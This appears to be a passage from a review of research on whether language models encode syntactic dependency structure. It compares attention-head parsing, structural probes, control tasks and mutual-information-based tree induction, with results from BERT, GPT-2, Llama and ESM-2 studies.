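### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, asked what kind of information produces these contacts. Classical methods start from an alignment, a table of related proteins with matching positions in the same column, and look for columns that vary together. Renaming the amino acids consistently, so that every A becomes a K, every K becomes an F and so on, doesn't change how the columns vary together. Batra and Keluskar prove that two classical methods give the same contacts after any such renaming.

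Batra and Keluskar computed the categorical Jacobian of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 for nine proteins before and after renaming their amino acids, and measured the share of the original predicted contacts that survived. When they renamed all 20 amino acids at random, 1.5% survived. When they exchanged names only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, 65.5% survived. On one protein, they compared this second kind of renaming with random substitutions at the same 76 of 104 positions. The renaming preserved 69.9% of the contacts and the substitutions preserved 1.3%, so the number of changed positions can't explain the loss. Larger models kept more contacts when similar amino acids were exchanged, but no more when all the amino acids were renamed at random.

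One objection is that a randomly renamed protein is unlike anything the model has processed. The equivalent change to English would replace every "dog" with "very" and every "chase" with "Tuesday", and we wouldn't expect BERT to parse the result. Batra and Keluskar reply that unfamiliarity, measured by the fall in the probability the model gives the sequence, stopped increasing once they had renamed six amino acids, but the share of surviving contacts kept falling, from 35.4% at that point to 1.5% with all 20 renamed.

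This reply is only partly convincing. The measure of unfamiliarity may have reached its limit, and fewer contacts survived in sequences that were more unfamiliar to the model (a correlation of −0.70). The classical methods also have an advantage, because researchers fit them afresh to the renamed alignment, while ESM-2 keeps what it learned from the original letters. Batra and Keluskar tried to correct for this with MSA Transformer, which reads the whole renamed alignment. Only 14.7% of its contacts survived, but it too had learned from the original letters. A model trained from scratch on renamed proteins should learn the same contacts.

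The test therefore rules out the idea that these models infer contacts from patterns of variation alone, regardless of the letters used. It is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' account that the model recognises familiar patterns of particular amino acids, since renaming would make those patterns unrecognisable.

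## Attention weights and trained probes

Thorstenson recovered protein contacts from attention weights with a single forward pass, and researchers had tried the same method on sentences years earlier. Every attention head assigns a weight to each ordered pair of tokens, so one can build a tree from these weights without gradients or masking. Researchers can also train a probe on the hidden states, using gold trees as examples. Probes score highest among these methods, but part of each score may come from the probe's training.

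### Why an attention weight is not an influence

Attention weights set the proportions in which a head mixes the vectors from different positions, but not the size of those vectors. Suppose a head at the position of "are" gives "the" a weight of 0.8 and "keys" a weight of 0.2. If the vector it takes from "the" has length 0.1 and the one from "keys" has length 5, their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 1, so "keys" contributes far more despite its smaller weight.

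The layer then adds the output of its heads to the hidden state already at that position. For BERT, Vigneaux and colleagues write this step as

$$x_i' = L\big(x_i + A(x_1, \dots, x_n)_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, $A$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $L$ is a normalisation. A head's weights add up to one even if $A$ is tiny compared with $x_i$ and the layer leaves the hidden state almost unchanged.

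The hidden state at a position also comes to mix information from many words, as Brunner and colleagues showed using gradient shares. A head in layer 10 that attends to the position of "cabinet" may therefore pick up information about "keys".

BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a text, can receive large attention weights that have little effect on the model's output. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT on texts of up to 128 tokens, most with two separators. Equal attention to all tokens would give the two separators about 1.6% of the total, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half. The researchers then computed the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to separators were very small, so changing those weights would barely affect the output.

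Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Deleting the separator's column from the attention matrix before building a tree removes the most misleading weights, but the remaining weights don't show how much each head matters for a given word.

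### Heads that follow one relation

Clark and colleagues treated each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base as a parser that links every word to the other word it gives the most weight. They tested links in both directions on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Htut and colleagues ran a similar test with the 384 heads of BERT-large on the English sentences of PUD, but ignored the direction of links. For each relation, the table shows the accuracy of the best head and of a baseline that always picks the word at the relation's most common offset.

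| Relation | Clark and colleagues: best head | Fixed offset | Htut and colleagues: best head | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Auxiliary | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 |
| Adjectival modifier | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adverbial modifier | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

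The best heads for objects beat the fixed offset by about 46 points in both studies, which is strong evidence that these heads follow more than position. The advantage is much smaller for subjects and modifiers. For compound nouns, Clark and colleagues' best head scored 70.4%, compared with 70.2% for the fixed offset.

Choosing the best of several hundred heads requires gold parse trees. It could also produce a high score by luck, but luck explains little here, because the best head for objects in a BERT-large with random weights identified only 12.9% of them.

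No single head does well on every relation. The best overall head in Clark and colleagues' test had a UAS of 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's weights. The best tree scores in each layer were usually above that of a chain linking neighbouring words, but not by much, even with the gold root supplied. They concluded that some BERT heads specialise in particular relations, but none does well across all of them.

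When Htut and colleagues trained BERT further on CoLA's judgements of grammatical acceptability, the best heads were about as accurate as before. Training on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, had a larger effect on some long dependencies, raising accuracy on adverbial clauses from 26.6% to 34.5%. One might have expected CoLA to improve the syntactic heads more, since it tests grammar and MNLI tests meaning.

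### Combining heads

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, in *Universal Dependencies according to BERT*, built much better trees by averaging heads. They had noticed that different heads can cover different parts of the same relation. One head linked adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, and another linked them to more distant nouns, as in "a stable, green economy".

For each relation and direction, they started with the most accurate head and added up to three more if this improved accuracy on a set of parsed sentences. They then gave each pair of words its highest score under any relation and ran the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm from the gold root. On PUD, this gave 52.0% of words the correct head, compared with 35.5% for the neighbour chain. Using only one head per relation and direction gave 37.4%, so nearly all of the gain over the neighbour chain came from averaging several heads.

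Separating the relations helped very little. Eight heads chosen without regard to relation, four for each direction, reached 51.2%. The method also needs little annotation, since 20 parsed sentences were enough to reach 43.6%.

The method worked less well in some other languages. With multilingual BERT, the trees had 51.0% of heads correct in English and 48.3% in French, well above the best chain. But they had only 28.8% correct in Korean, against 49.3% for a chain, and 29.3% in Turkish, against 38.8%. Both languages put the verb last, and Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that BERT's training data contained less text in such languages.

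Clark and colleagues went further and trained a small parser on the attention weights. If $a^k_{ij}$ is the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in attention head $k$, the simplest version gives word $i$ the following probability of being the syntactic head of word $j$:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\, a^k_{ij} + u_k\, a^k_{ji}\Big).$$

Training on gold trees sets the 288 parameters $w_k$ and $u_k$. A larger version, which also adjusts these parameters for each pair of words, reached a UAS of 77%, much higher than the same parser applied to a BERT whose attention layers had random weights. Syntactic information is therefore spread across many heads, and training on gold trees makes it much easier to recover.

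### Averaging over substitutes

Two words may also attend to each other because they have similar meanings or refer to the same thing. In *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, Jian and Reddy try to remove such effects by averaging attention over many sentences with the same structure. If "kids" is the subject of "run", replacing "kids" with "girls" doesn't change the dependency. Attention due to a particular pair of words should change with each substitution, while attention due to syntax should remain.

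Their method masks each word in turn and takes BERT's most likely replacements of the same part of speech. It runs BERT on each new sentence, averages the attention from the replaced position across these sentences, and builds a tree with Prim's algorithm. All the attention weights come from one layer, averaged over its heads.

The improvement on ordinary text is small but consistent. With ten substitutes per word, UUAS rose from 55.7% to 57.6% on *Wall Street Journal* sentences of at most ten words, and from 44.3% to 46.4% on PUD. Simply linking each word to the next scored 53% and 42% on similar data in Hoover and colleagues' work, so the method does only about four points better.

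Jian and Reddy's method linked the main verb to its subject in 79.5% of sentences such as "The pilot that the minister likes cooks". A neighbour chain always fails on these sentences because it links "cooks" to "likes". An earlier method by Zhang and Hashimoto, which uses the statistical association between words under BERT's predictions, found the correct link in 8.9% of them.

Attention in the original sentence already recovered 71.1% of these links, so most of that gap does not come from substitution. Substitution added 8.4 points, and 8.3 in sentences like "The customer that hates the skater swims", where recall reached 63.0%. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted a link from the verb to the subject's determiner as correct. Still, the comparison shows that an overall score gives little information. Zhang and Hashimoto's method scored slightly higher on the short newspaper sentences,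 at 58.7%.

Jian and Reddy also applied substitution to the head-selection method of Limisiewicz and colleagues. Three substitutes per word raised its UAS on PUD from 52.8% to 54.5%, but five gave only 54%. This version didn't check parts of speech, and English has so few determiners that some later substitutes for "the" probably weren't determiners.

Their trees matched SUD better than UD, and the scores for individual relations help explain why. In "He sat on the chair", UD links "sat" to "chair", while SUD links "sat" to "on". The trees recovered only 2.3% of these oblique links in UD, but 79.3% of links in the corresponding SUD relation.

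### Paths of more than one link

Causal models show a similar preference. *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention heads follow paths of two or three UD links. For example, UD connects "sat" to "on" through "chair", although SUD would link them directly. For each type of link or path, the study identified the head that most often gave its highest weight to the right word, ignoring direction. The table shows the percentage of cases in which that head did so, for all pairs of words and for pairs that aren't neighbours.

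| Link or path | GPT-2 XL: all | Not neighbours | Llama 3 8B: all | Not neighbours | Qwen3-8B: all | Not neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to noun ("sat"–"chair") | 40.5 | 40.7 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| Verb to preposition ("sat"–"on") | 71.1 | 56.6 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 62.6 | 56.3 |
| Noun to noun ("head"–"firm" in "head of a firm") | 42.3 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 31.8 | 32.0 |
| Noun to preposition ("head"–"of") | 76.4 | 37.3 | 82.9 | 41.5 | 78.8 | 44.0 |
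| Two coordinated words ("cats and dogs") | 39.1 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| First coordinated word to "and" | 45.6 | 37.4 | 51.9 | 36.1 | 48.5 | 31.9 |

Sashida and colleagues conclude that the main patterns persist when neighbouring words are excluded. The table supports this for verbs and prepositions, but not in general. Without neighbours, the two-link path falls below the single link for coordination in all three models and for nouns in two of them. Much of the apparent preference for paths is therefore a preference for the next or previous word.

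They also tested whether the model depends on these heads. Their intervention leaves a head's weight on the first token unchanged, to avoid disturbing the attention sink, and spreads the rest evenly over the other available positions. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 become roughly 0.6, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13. The head still gathers information but no longer selects particular words.

In GPT-2 XL, flattening the 10% of heads that best followed the verb–noun link lowered accuracy on BLiMP's grammatical contrasts by 1.4 percentage points. The drop was 4.8 points for the verb–preposition path and 7.1 for both sets together. On LAMBADA, the corresponding drops were 4.7, 25.2 and 33.0 points. Each drop was larger than that from flattening the same number of random heads.

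The heads affect accuracy, but perhaps not because they track syntax. Accuracy fell much further on LAMBADA, which isn't a test of grammar, and heads that link verbs to prepositions often attend to nearby words, which a model needs to do for many purposes. Flattening random heads doesn't control for this. A better control would be to flatten heads that attend to nearby words equally often but follow no particular relation.

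### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for trees in the hidden states instead of the attention weights. Their structural probe is a matrix $B$, trained so that for every two words in a sentence

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_T(i,j),$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the words' hidden states in one layer and $d_T(i,j)$ is the number of links between them in the gold tree.

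The formula uses squared distance because squared distances can match the path lengths in a tree exactly. In "dogs chase small cats", we can put "chase" at $(0,0,0)$, "dogs" at $(1,0,0)$, "cats" at $(0,1,0)$ and "small" at $(0,1,1)$. Each link then has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The path from "dogs" to "small" has three links, and by Pythagoras the squared distance between the two words is $1+1+1=3$. The same construction works for any tree if the space has enough dimensions.

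Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the average difference between the two sides of the formula. To parse a new sentence, one computes the distance between every pair of words and takes the spanning tree with the smallest total distance. A second probe uses the squared length of each word's transformed vector to predict the word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root.

On *Wall Street Journal* sentences, Hewitt and Manning reached a UUAS of 79.8% with layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% with layer 15 of BERT-large. The neighbour chain, which links each word to the next, recovers about half the links in such text. No method that isn't trained on gold trees comes close to Hewitt and Manning's scores.

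### What the training contributes

With 64 rows, the probe's matrix for BERT-base has 49,152 trainable parameters, and Vigneaux and colleagues trained theirs on about 800,000 gold links. The probe might therefore learn facts about English from the gold trees, such as which words usually attach to which, and need little from the hidden states except each word's identity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for whether a probe is memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains it using part-of-speech tags. A probe could label "walk" a verb just by memorising that word. For the control task, one therefore gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, relabels the corpus with these tags and trains the probe again. A probe that can learn the random tags is good at memorising. Selectivity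 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate on part-of-speech tagging as probes with a hidden layer, but more selective. For dependency links, the hidden layer raised accuracy, and a different design could make those probes more selective with a small loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to keep a network from memorising its training data, often didn't make them more selective.

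Low selectivity has more than one explanation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets tags by prompting the language model. It scored about 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on random ones, making it the least selective method in the comparison. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain the answers to a random task. This doubt seems justified, because a random tag depends only on the word's identity, which hidden states usually contain. A control task therefore measures how easily a probe can exploit word identity, but not whether it did so on the real task.

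In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two kinds of probe on normal text and tested them on grammatical nonsense like "The wugs to the blick are daxy", which removed the clues that word meanings provide. Performance fell for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and one of the probes lost 15.4 UUAS points on average. The researchers conclude that these probes don't isolate syntax from meaning.

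The fall might also occur because the language model's hidden states contain less syntactic information for unfamiliar words. The protein experiments of Batra and Keluskar had the same ambiguity. Either way, meaning contributes to the usual score.

There is also good evidence that the probe depends on what the model has learned. Vigneaux and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a RoBERTa model pretrained on sentences with shuffled words, and its UUAS was 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base. Random links would score about 9.3% on a 20-word sentence, so training on gold trees alone wasn't enough for the probe to parse. The score is surprisingly low, however, since even the identities and positions of the words should allow better guesses.

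### Long, deep and varied dependencies

Recent studies examine which links the probes get right. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large and tested them on web text and 80,000 constructed sentences. Accuracy fell as linked words got farther apart and as the head got deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten links, the probe was no better than the hidden states without a trained matrix.

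Constructed sentences separate the effect of distance from that of depth. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs lengthen the subject–verb link without adding another noun. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points at a distance of just three words. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the most deeply nested subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are also the closest together. The probes recovered such inner pairs more often than outer ones, so distance matters more than depth.

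The probe's failures include sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", which is nearly identical to the example used in the earlier sections. The probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong parses than correct ones. The problem was less severe in BERT, which reads in both directions. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards linking neighbours.

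The probe's errors also differ from the model's. A language model is more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the two nouns differ in number, but the probe made more mistakes when they had the same number. The probe's failure on a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model processed the sentence incorrectly.

A word's predictability had almost no effect on accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes should handle nonsense better than long or deep links. That seems to conflict with Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's results. But unlike an invented word, an unexpected English word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech.

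Vigneaux and colleagues scored 42 relations separately in five models. The probes did best on fixed expressions such as "as well as" and on passive auxiliaries, and worst on adverbial clauses and loosely joined clauses. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since the training data contained 7,448 passive auxiliaries and 6,210 adverbial clauses.

Distance explains much of it, and so does the variety of words that can be the head. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety with a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

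$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's heads that are word $x$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads, $H$ is 1 bit when they are unrelated, 0.42 when their similarity is 0.5, and 0 when they are interchangeable. For BERT-base, each additional bit lowered the share of links recovered by about eight percentage points among relations with similar distances. Distance and head variety together explained 74% of the variation between relations.

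Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the models represent syntactic relations less abstractly than linguists do, because the representation depends on the particular words. The probe could also produce this dependence, because a single linear map has to work for every head of a relation. This is harder when the heads' hidden states are spread widely, even if the model handles all of them equally well.

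Depth may also help explain why Kulmizev and colleagues found that probes usually fit UD better than SUD. SUD trees are usually taller. The example sentence about the keys is three links deep in UD and four in SUD. Across the languages they tested, UD's advantage correlated strongly with this difference in height, and it was largest for prepositions and determiners. If probes are less accurate on deep trees, they could fit UD better even if the model encoded both equally well.

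### From phrases to clauses across the layers

Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, used structural probes to find at which layer of BERT each part of a syntax tree becomes readable. They trained a probe for each layer on 40,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences and scored local structure (links inside a phrase, such as the subject) separately from global structure (links between the main verb and its direct dependents).

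For each structure they computed an expected layer, the average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much UUAS rises at each. If UUAS rises by 30 points at layer 2 and by another 10 at layer 6, the expected layer is $(30 \times 2 + 10 \times 6)/40 = 3$. For every type of sentence they tested, in both BERT-base and BERT-large, the global structure had a higher expected layer than the phrases. They describe this as bottom-up construction.

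Distance could produce the same order, since the links of the main verb are often longer than those inside a phrase. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers generally recover longer links better. Comparing local and global links of equal length would show whether the type of structure also matters.

Someya and colleagues also report that the layer at which the global structure appears is related to the model's success on subject-verb agreement. Their test sentences included "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". The evidence for this relationship is weak because BERT-base scored the grammatical version higher in 984 of 1,000 pairs, which leaves only 16 failures to compare with the successes.

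### Structure outside the annotation scheme

A probe trained on UD distances may still respond to distinctions that UD ignores. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested 13 causal models on 1,000 sets of questions like these:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

UD directly links the second pronoun and the last verb in all three sentence types. But at most layers in all 13 models, the probe's distance between these words was larger in the "expect" sentences and smaller in the "think" sentences than in the "see" sentences. The intervening "to" could explain the increase but not the decrease, since the two words are adjacent in both the "see" and the "think" sentences.

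Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases. In Chomsky's Minimalist Program, a phase is a part of a sentence that becomes largely closed to further operations once it is complete. "He ate" forms a full clause, which is a phase, and they propose that models represent words in the same phase as closer together. The Minimalist Program does not cover hidden states, so this proposal is an additional assumption.

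They then replaced the hidden state of "expect" with that of "think", leaving the words unchanged, and made the reverse swap. If the probe tracks phases, inserting "think" should move the pronoun closer to the last verb and further from "what". In 8 of the 13 models, both distances changed as predicted for both swaps.

This rules out sentence length and verb form as complete explanations. But "think" and "expect" also lead a model to predict different kinds of clause, and many theories of grammar distinguish those clauses without phases. The result is therefore better evidence that UD scores don't capture some of the syntax in hidden states than that models follow a particular theory. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' predictions depend on this structure.

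### The methods compared

The table lists the best reported results for each kind of method. The compute figures are for one 20-word sentence and exclude training and the selection of heads or layers.

| Method | What it measures | Use of gold trees | Cost | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores (Yin and Neubig) | Effect of a small change to a word on the choice between two predictions | None to compute the scores | 1 forward and up to 19 backward passes | No tree score; mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for subjects (random: 0.49) |
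| ΔLP (Oh and Schuler) | Loss of log-probability without a word's contribution | Number of links for each word | 1 forward pass | 56.2% of links, *Wall Street Journal* |
| Interaction scores (Jumelet and Zuidema) | Joint effect of two words on acceptability | None to compute the scores | 191 forward passes for pair ablation | No tree score; average relative rank of 0.757 (random: 0.5) |
| Perturbed Masking (Wu and colleagues) | Change in a hidden state when another word is masked | Root | 210 forward passes | UAS 58.6%, short *Wall Street Journal* sentences; 41.7%, PUD |
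| Single attention head (Clark and colleagues) | Attention weight | Choice of head | 1 forward pass | UAS 34.5%, *Wall Street Journal* |
| Attention with substitution (Jian and Reddy) | Average attention over sentences of the same structure | Choice of layer | About 220 forward passes | UUAS 57.6%, short *Wall Street Journal* sentences; 47.0%, PUD |
| Combined heads (Limisiewicz and colleagues) | Average attention of selected heads | Choice of heads; root | 1 forward pass | UAS 52.0%, PUD; 54.5% with substitution |
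| Attention probe (Clark and colleagues) | Weighted sum of attention from all heads | Training | 1 forward pass | UAS 77%, *Wall Street Journal* |
| Structural probe (Hewitt and Manning) | Distance between transformed hidden states | Training | 1 forward pass | UUAS 82.5%, *Wall Street Journal* |

One can't rank the methods by the last column, because it mixes UAS, UUAS and rank measures, and results on short sentences with results on full-length ones. The annotation also differs: the *Wall Street Journal* trees used by Clark and colleagues and by Jian and Reddy attach nouns to prepositions, whereas PUD follows UD. Clark and colleagues similarly noted that their own probe isn't directly comparable to the structural probe, which uses only one layer and learns distances instead of heads.

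How much a method relies on gold trees matters most when comparing scores. A trained probe's score measures how much of the annotation scheme a probe can learn to read from the model, while an untrained method's score measures how closely values the model already computes, such as attention weights, match that scheme. Matching the scheme without training is harder, so a probe that scores 30 points higher hasn't necessarily found more syntax.

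The fairest comparison in the table is between Perturbed Masking and combined heads. Both used BERT-base, PUD, UAS and the gold root, and their neighbour chains scored almost the same, at 35.0% and 35.5%. Combined heads did better by about ten points, but they used 1,000 parsed sentences to choose the heads. With only 20 parsed sentences, they still led by 1.9 points, even though Perturbed Masking had the advantage of an algorithm that forbids crossing links.

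## Statistical association and syntactic dependency

The untrained methods in the table above can recover parse trees only if the words a tree links are also the words that best predict each other. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Two words joined by a syntactic dependency are statistically dependent, even given the rest of the sentence.
2. A well-trained language model learns these conditional distributions.
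3. Gradients or masking measure the conditional dependence between two words.

Strictly, the premises support only the claim that syntactic dependencies get non-zero scores. The usual conclusion is the converse, that strong scores mark syntactic dependencies. That conclusion also requires that words without a syntactic link be statistically independent given the rest of the sentence, or at least less dependent on each other than linked words are.

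### Association between heads and dependents

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Oh and Schuler used to measure word association, has two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(x;y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}.$$

*Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction*, a 1998 thesis, assumes that words with high mutual information are likely to be syntactically related. In an example based on 227 million words, mostly from the news, "Northern" carries 12.6 bits of information by itself but adds only 1.48 bits once "Ireland" is known, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is 11.12 bits.

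Mutual information is the average PMI over all pairs of words, weighted by how often each pair occurs. Futrell, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information*, tested the assumption on 320 million words of automatically parsed web text. They compared pairs linked by a dependency with unlinked pairs at the same distance and in the same order. Their estimates for individual words were unreliable, since randomly shuffled pairs, whose true mutual information is zero, were estimated at 0.47 bits. The estimates became more reliable when they replaced words with parts of speech or with 300 clusters of similar words. Linked pairs then had higher mutual information than unlinked pairs at every distance, up to seven intervening words.

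Futrell and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose we approximate the probability of a sentence by letting each word depend only on its head. The approximation is best when we choose heads to maximize the mutual information between heads and dependents. They propose that linguists implicitly make this choice. In "the green car", for example, the head "car" explains why "the" can occur.

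If this approximation were exact, unlinked words would be independent given the rest of the sentence, as the argument requires. But in real sentences, unlinked words can help predict each other. Given the verb "cut", "barber" predicts "hair" and "gardener" predicts "grass", even though the subject and object both depend on the verb, not on each other. Futrell and colleagues agree that the strongest form of the assumption is too strong for natural language.

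Their evidence also consists of averages, so it doesn't show that a word's head is its strongest associate in any particular sentence. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts an early study by Church and Hanks, who found that, among the objects of "drink", "coffee" has especially high PMI with the verb. If association varies this much within one grammatical relation, it must reflect meaning as well as grammar.

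### Association in context

PMI ignores the rest of the sentence, while dependencies don't. Hoover and colleagues compare "I see that the crows retreated" with "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated". "Crows" and "retreated" have the same PMI in both, but only the first sentence links them. Hoover and colleagues therefore define a contextual version, which they estimate with a masked model:

$$\mathrm{CPMI}(w_i; w_j \mid W) = \log \frac{p(w_i \mid W_{-i})}{p(w_i \mid W_{-i,j})}.$$

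Here $W_{-i}$ is the sentence with word $i$ masked, and $W_{-i,j}$ is the sentence with words $i$ and $j$ masked. This is the probability version of Perturbed Masking with log-probabilities instead of probabilities.

"Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence" (Hoover et al., 2021) scored word pairs by their estimated pointwise mutual information, then built the highest-scoring tree without crossing links for each of 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Trees from seven transformers had an unlabelled undirected attachment score (UUAS), the share of annotated dependencies recovered ignoring label and direction, of 38% to 48%. Linking each word to the next scored 49%. Trees from Word2Vec, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, scored 39%.

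Several controls failed to raise the match:

- **Parts of speech.** The meanings of words might drown out the grammar. Hoover and colleagues therefore trained a small probe to predict the part of speech at each position and computed CPMI from its probabilities. The best result was again 48%, and XLNet large fell from 41% to as low as 32%.
- **Training on syntax.** A recurrent network that also learned to reconstruct parse trees scored 45%, compared with 44% for the same network without that training. This control is fairly weak, since the network learned from a single treebank and used only the preceding words.
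- **Quality of prediction.** Trees were hardly more accurate for sentences that a model predicted well. When Hoover and colleagues followed BERT through training, tree accuracy peaked after about 100,000 steps, but BERT's predictions kept improving until about a million.
- **Other languages.** With multilingual BERT, scores for 20 languages ranged from 34% in Japanese to 52% in Polish. The trees beat the neighbour chain by four points in German and lost to it by nine in Korean.

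The training result damages the argument most. If conditional dependence between words were mostly syntactic, a model that estimated it better should also produce better trees.

A few relations did stand out. XLNet recovered 47% of direct objects, compared with 21% for the chain, and 43% of links like the one between "wants" and "leave" in "wants to leave", compared with 7%. But among words that weren't neighbours, no model recovered more than half the links of any relation. Hoover and colleagues conclude that statistical dependence, as these models capture it, does not predict linguistic dependency well.

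### Masked training as a search for direct links

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, are more optimistic. They start from a classical method for finding which variables depend directly on one another, which predicts each variable from all the others and keeps those that improve the prediction. Masked training does much the same with words.

One obstacle is that a shared topic makes all the words in a text dependent on one another. Zhang and Hashimoto prove that conditioning on the rest of the sentence limits this effect. If $Z$ is the topic and $R$ is the sentence without words $i$ and $j$, then

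$$I(x_i; x_j \mid R) - I(x_i; x_j \mid Z, R) \le 2H(Z \mid R),$$

where $I$ is conditional mutual information and $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the topic that remains after reading the rest. When the rest of the sentence settles the topic, the right side is zero, and the topic can't inflate the association. A short sentence may not settle it. Two equally likely topics leave one bit of uncertainty, so the bound allows up to two bits of association that come only from the topic.

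Their other main result supports the premise that models learn the right distributions. The error in a model's estimate of conditional mutual information is at most the average divergence between its predictions for a masked word and the true distribution. Masked training reduces this divergence, but the bound may be loose. A divergence of half a bit would allow an error of half a bit, which could exceed the true conditional mutual information of many word pairs. Nobody knows the true distribution well enough to measure BERT's divergence from it.

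BERT's separate predictions may also be inconsistent with each other. True PMI is symmetric, but as Hoover and colleagues point out, training doesn't force a model's estimates to be the same in both directions. BERT doesn't give a joint distribution over several masked words either. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) uses BERT to measure how much information a word carries about all the words after it, and has to make what it calls a strong assumption, that the masked words are independent of each other.

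These proofs connect masked training to direct statistical dependence and do not involve grammar. Zhang and Hashimoto then test by experiment whether that dependence is syntactic.

Their best score averages over the words that could fill the two positions, instead of using only the words in the sentence. Suppose singular and plural nouns are equally likely, and the determiner is "the" 80% of the time with either. Otherwise it is "this" before a singular and "these" before a plural. The PMI between "the" and a plural noun is zero. The PMI between "these" and a plural noun is 1 bit, because the plural doubles the probability of "these" from 0.1 to 0.2. The average PMI over all combinations, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 bits, so the two positions are dependent even though the words in "the keys" show no association.

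To estimate this average, Zhang and Hashimoto repeatedly drew new words for the two positions from BERT's predictions. They then built maximum spanning trees, with these results (UUAS in per cent):

| Trees | 389 sentences of at most 10 words | 200 sentences averaging 24 words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.5 | 9.1 |
| PMI without context | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| Conditional PMI (actual words) | 52.4 | 44.8 |
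| Neighbour chain | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| Conditional mutual information (average over possible words) | 58.7 | 50.6 |

### How far the two studies conflict

On the same 389 short sentences, using the same BERT model and allowing trees whose edges may cross, Hoover and colleagues report 51% for contextual PMI, close to Zhang and Hashimoto's 52.4%. Both figures are slightly below the neighbour-chain baseline's score.

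The disagreement is about what the averaging adds. It raises accuracy by about six points, enough to beat the chain. It also seems right in principle, because grammar restricts which words can fill a position. But on longer sentences it beats the chain by only 2.9 points, measured on 200 sentences. The 0.4-point margin of error that Zhang and Hashimoto report for this result covers the randomness of their sampling procedure but not the choice of sentences. Hoover and colleagues, who discuss the study, are less optimistic about parsing from a model's probabilities.

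The scores for single relations are better evidence for Zhang and Hashimoto's claim. On 5,000 further sentences, conditional mutual information recovered 59% of direct objects (against 30% for the chain), 43% of links between coordinated words (against 8%) and 34% of passive subjects (against 0.5%). A preference for neighbouring words can't explain these gains. But the method found only 51% of links inside compound numbers, while the chain found 93%.

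In one sentence it linked "or" to "either" instead of to the coordinated noun. Zhang and Hashimoto argue that such a link reflects a different definition of dependence, not an estimation error. That is fair, since "either" does predict "or", but in arguing this they concede much of Hoover and colleagues' claim that statistical and syntactic dependence are different relations that partly overlap. The overlap appears large for objects and small for many other relations.

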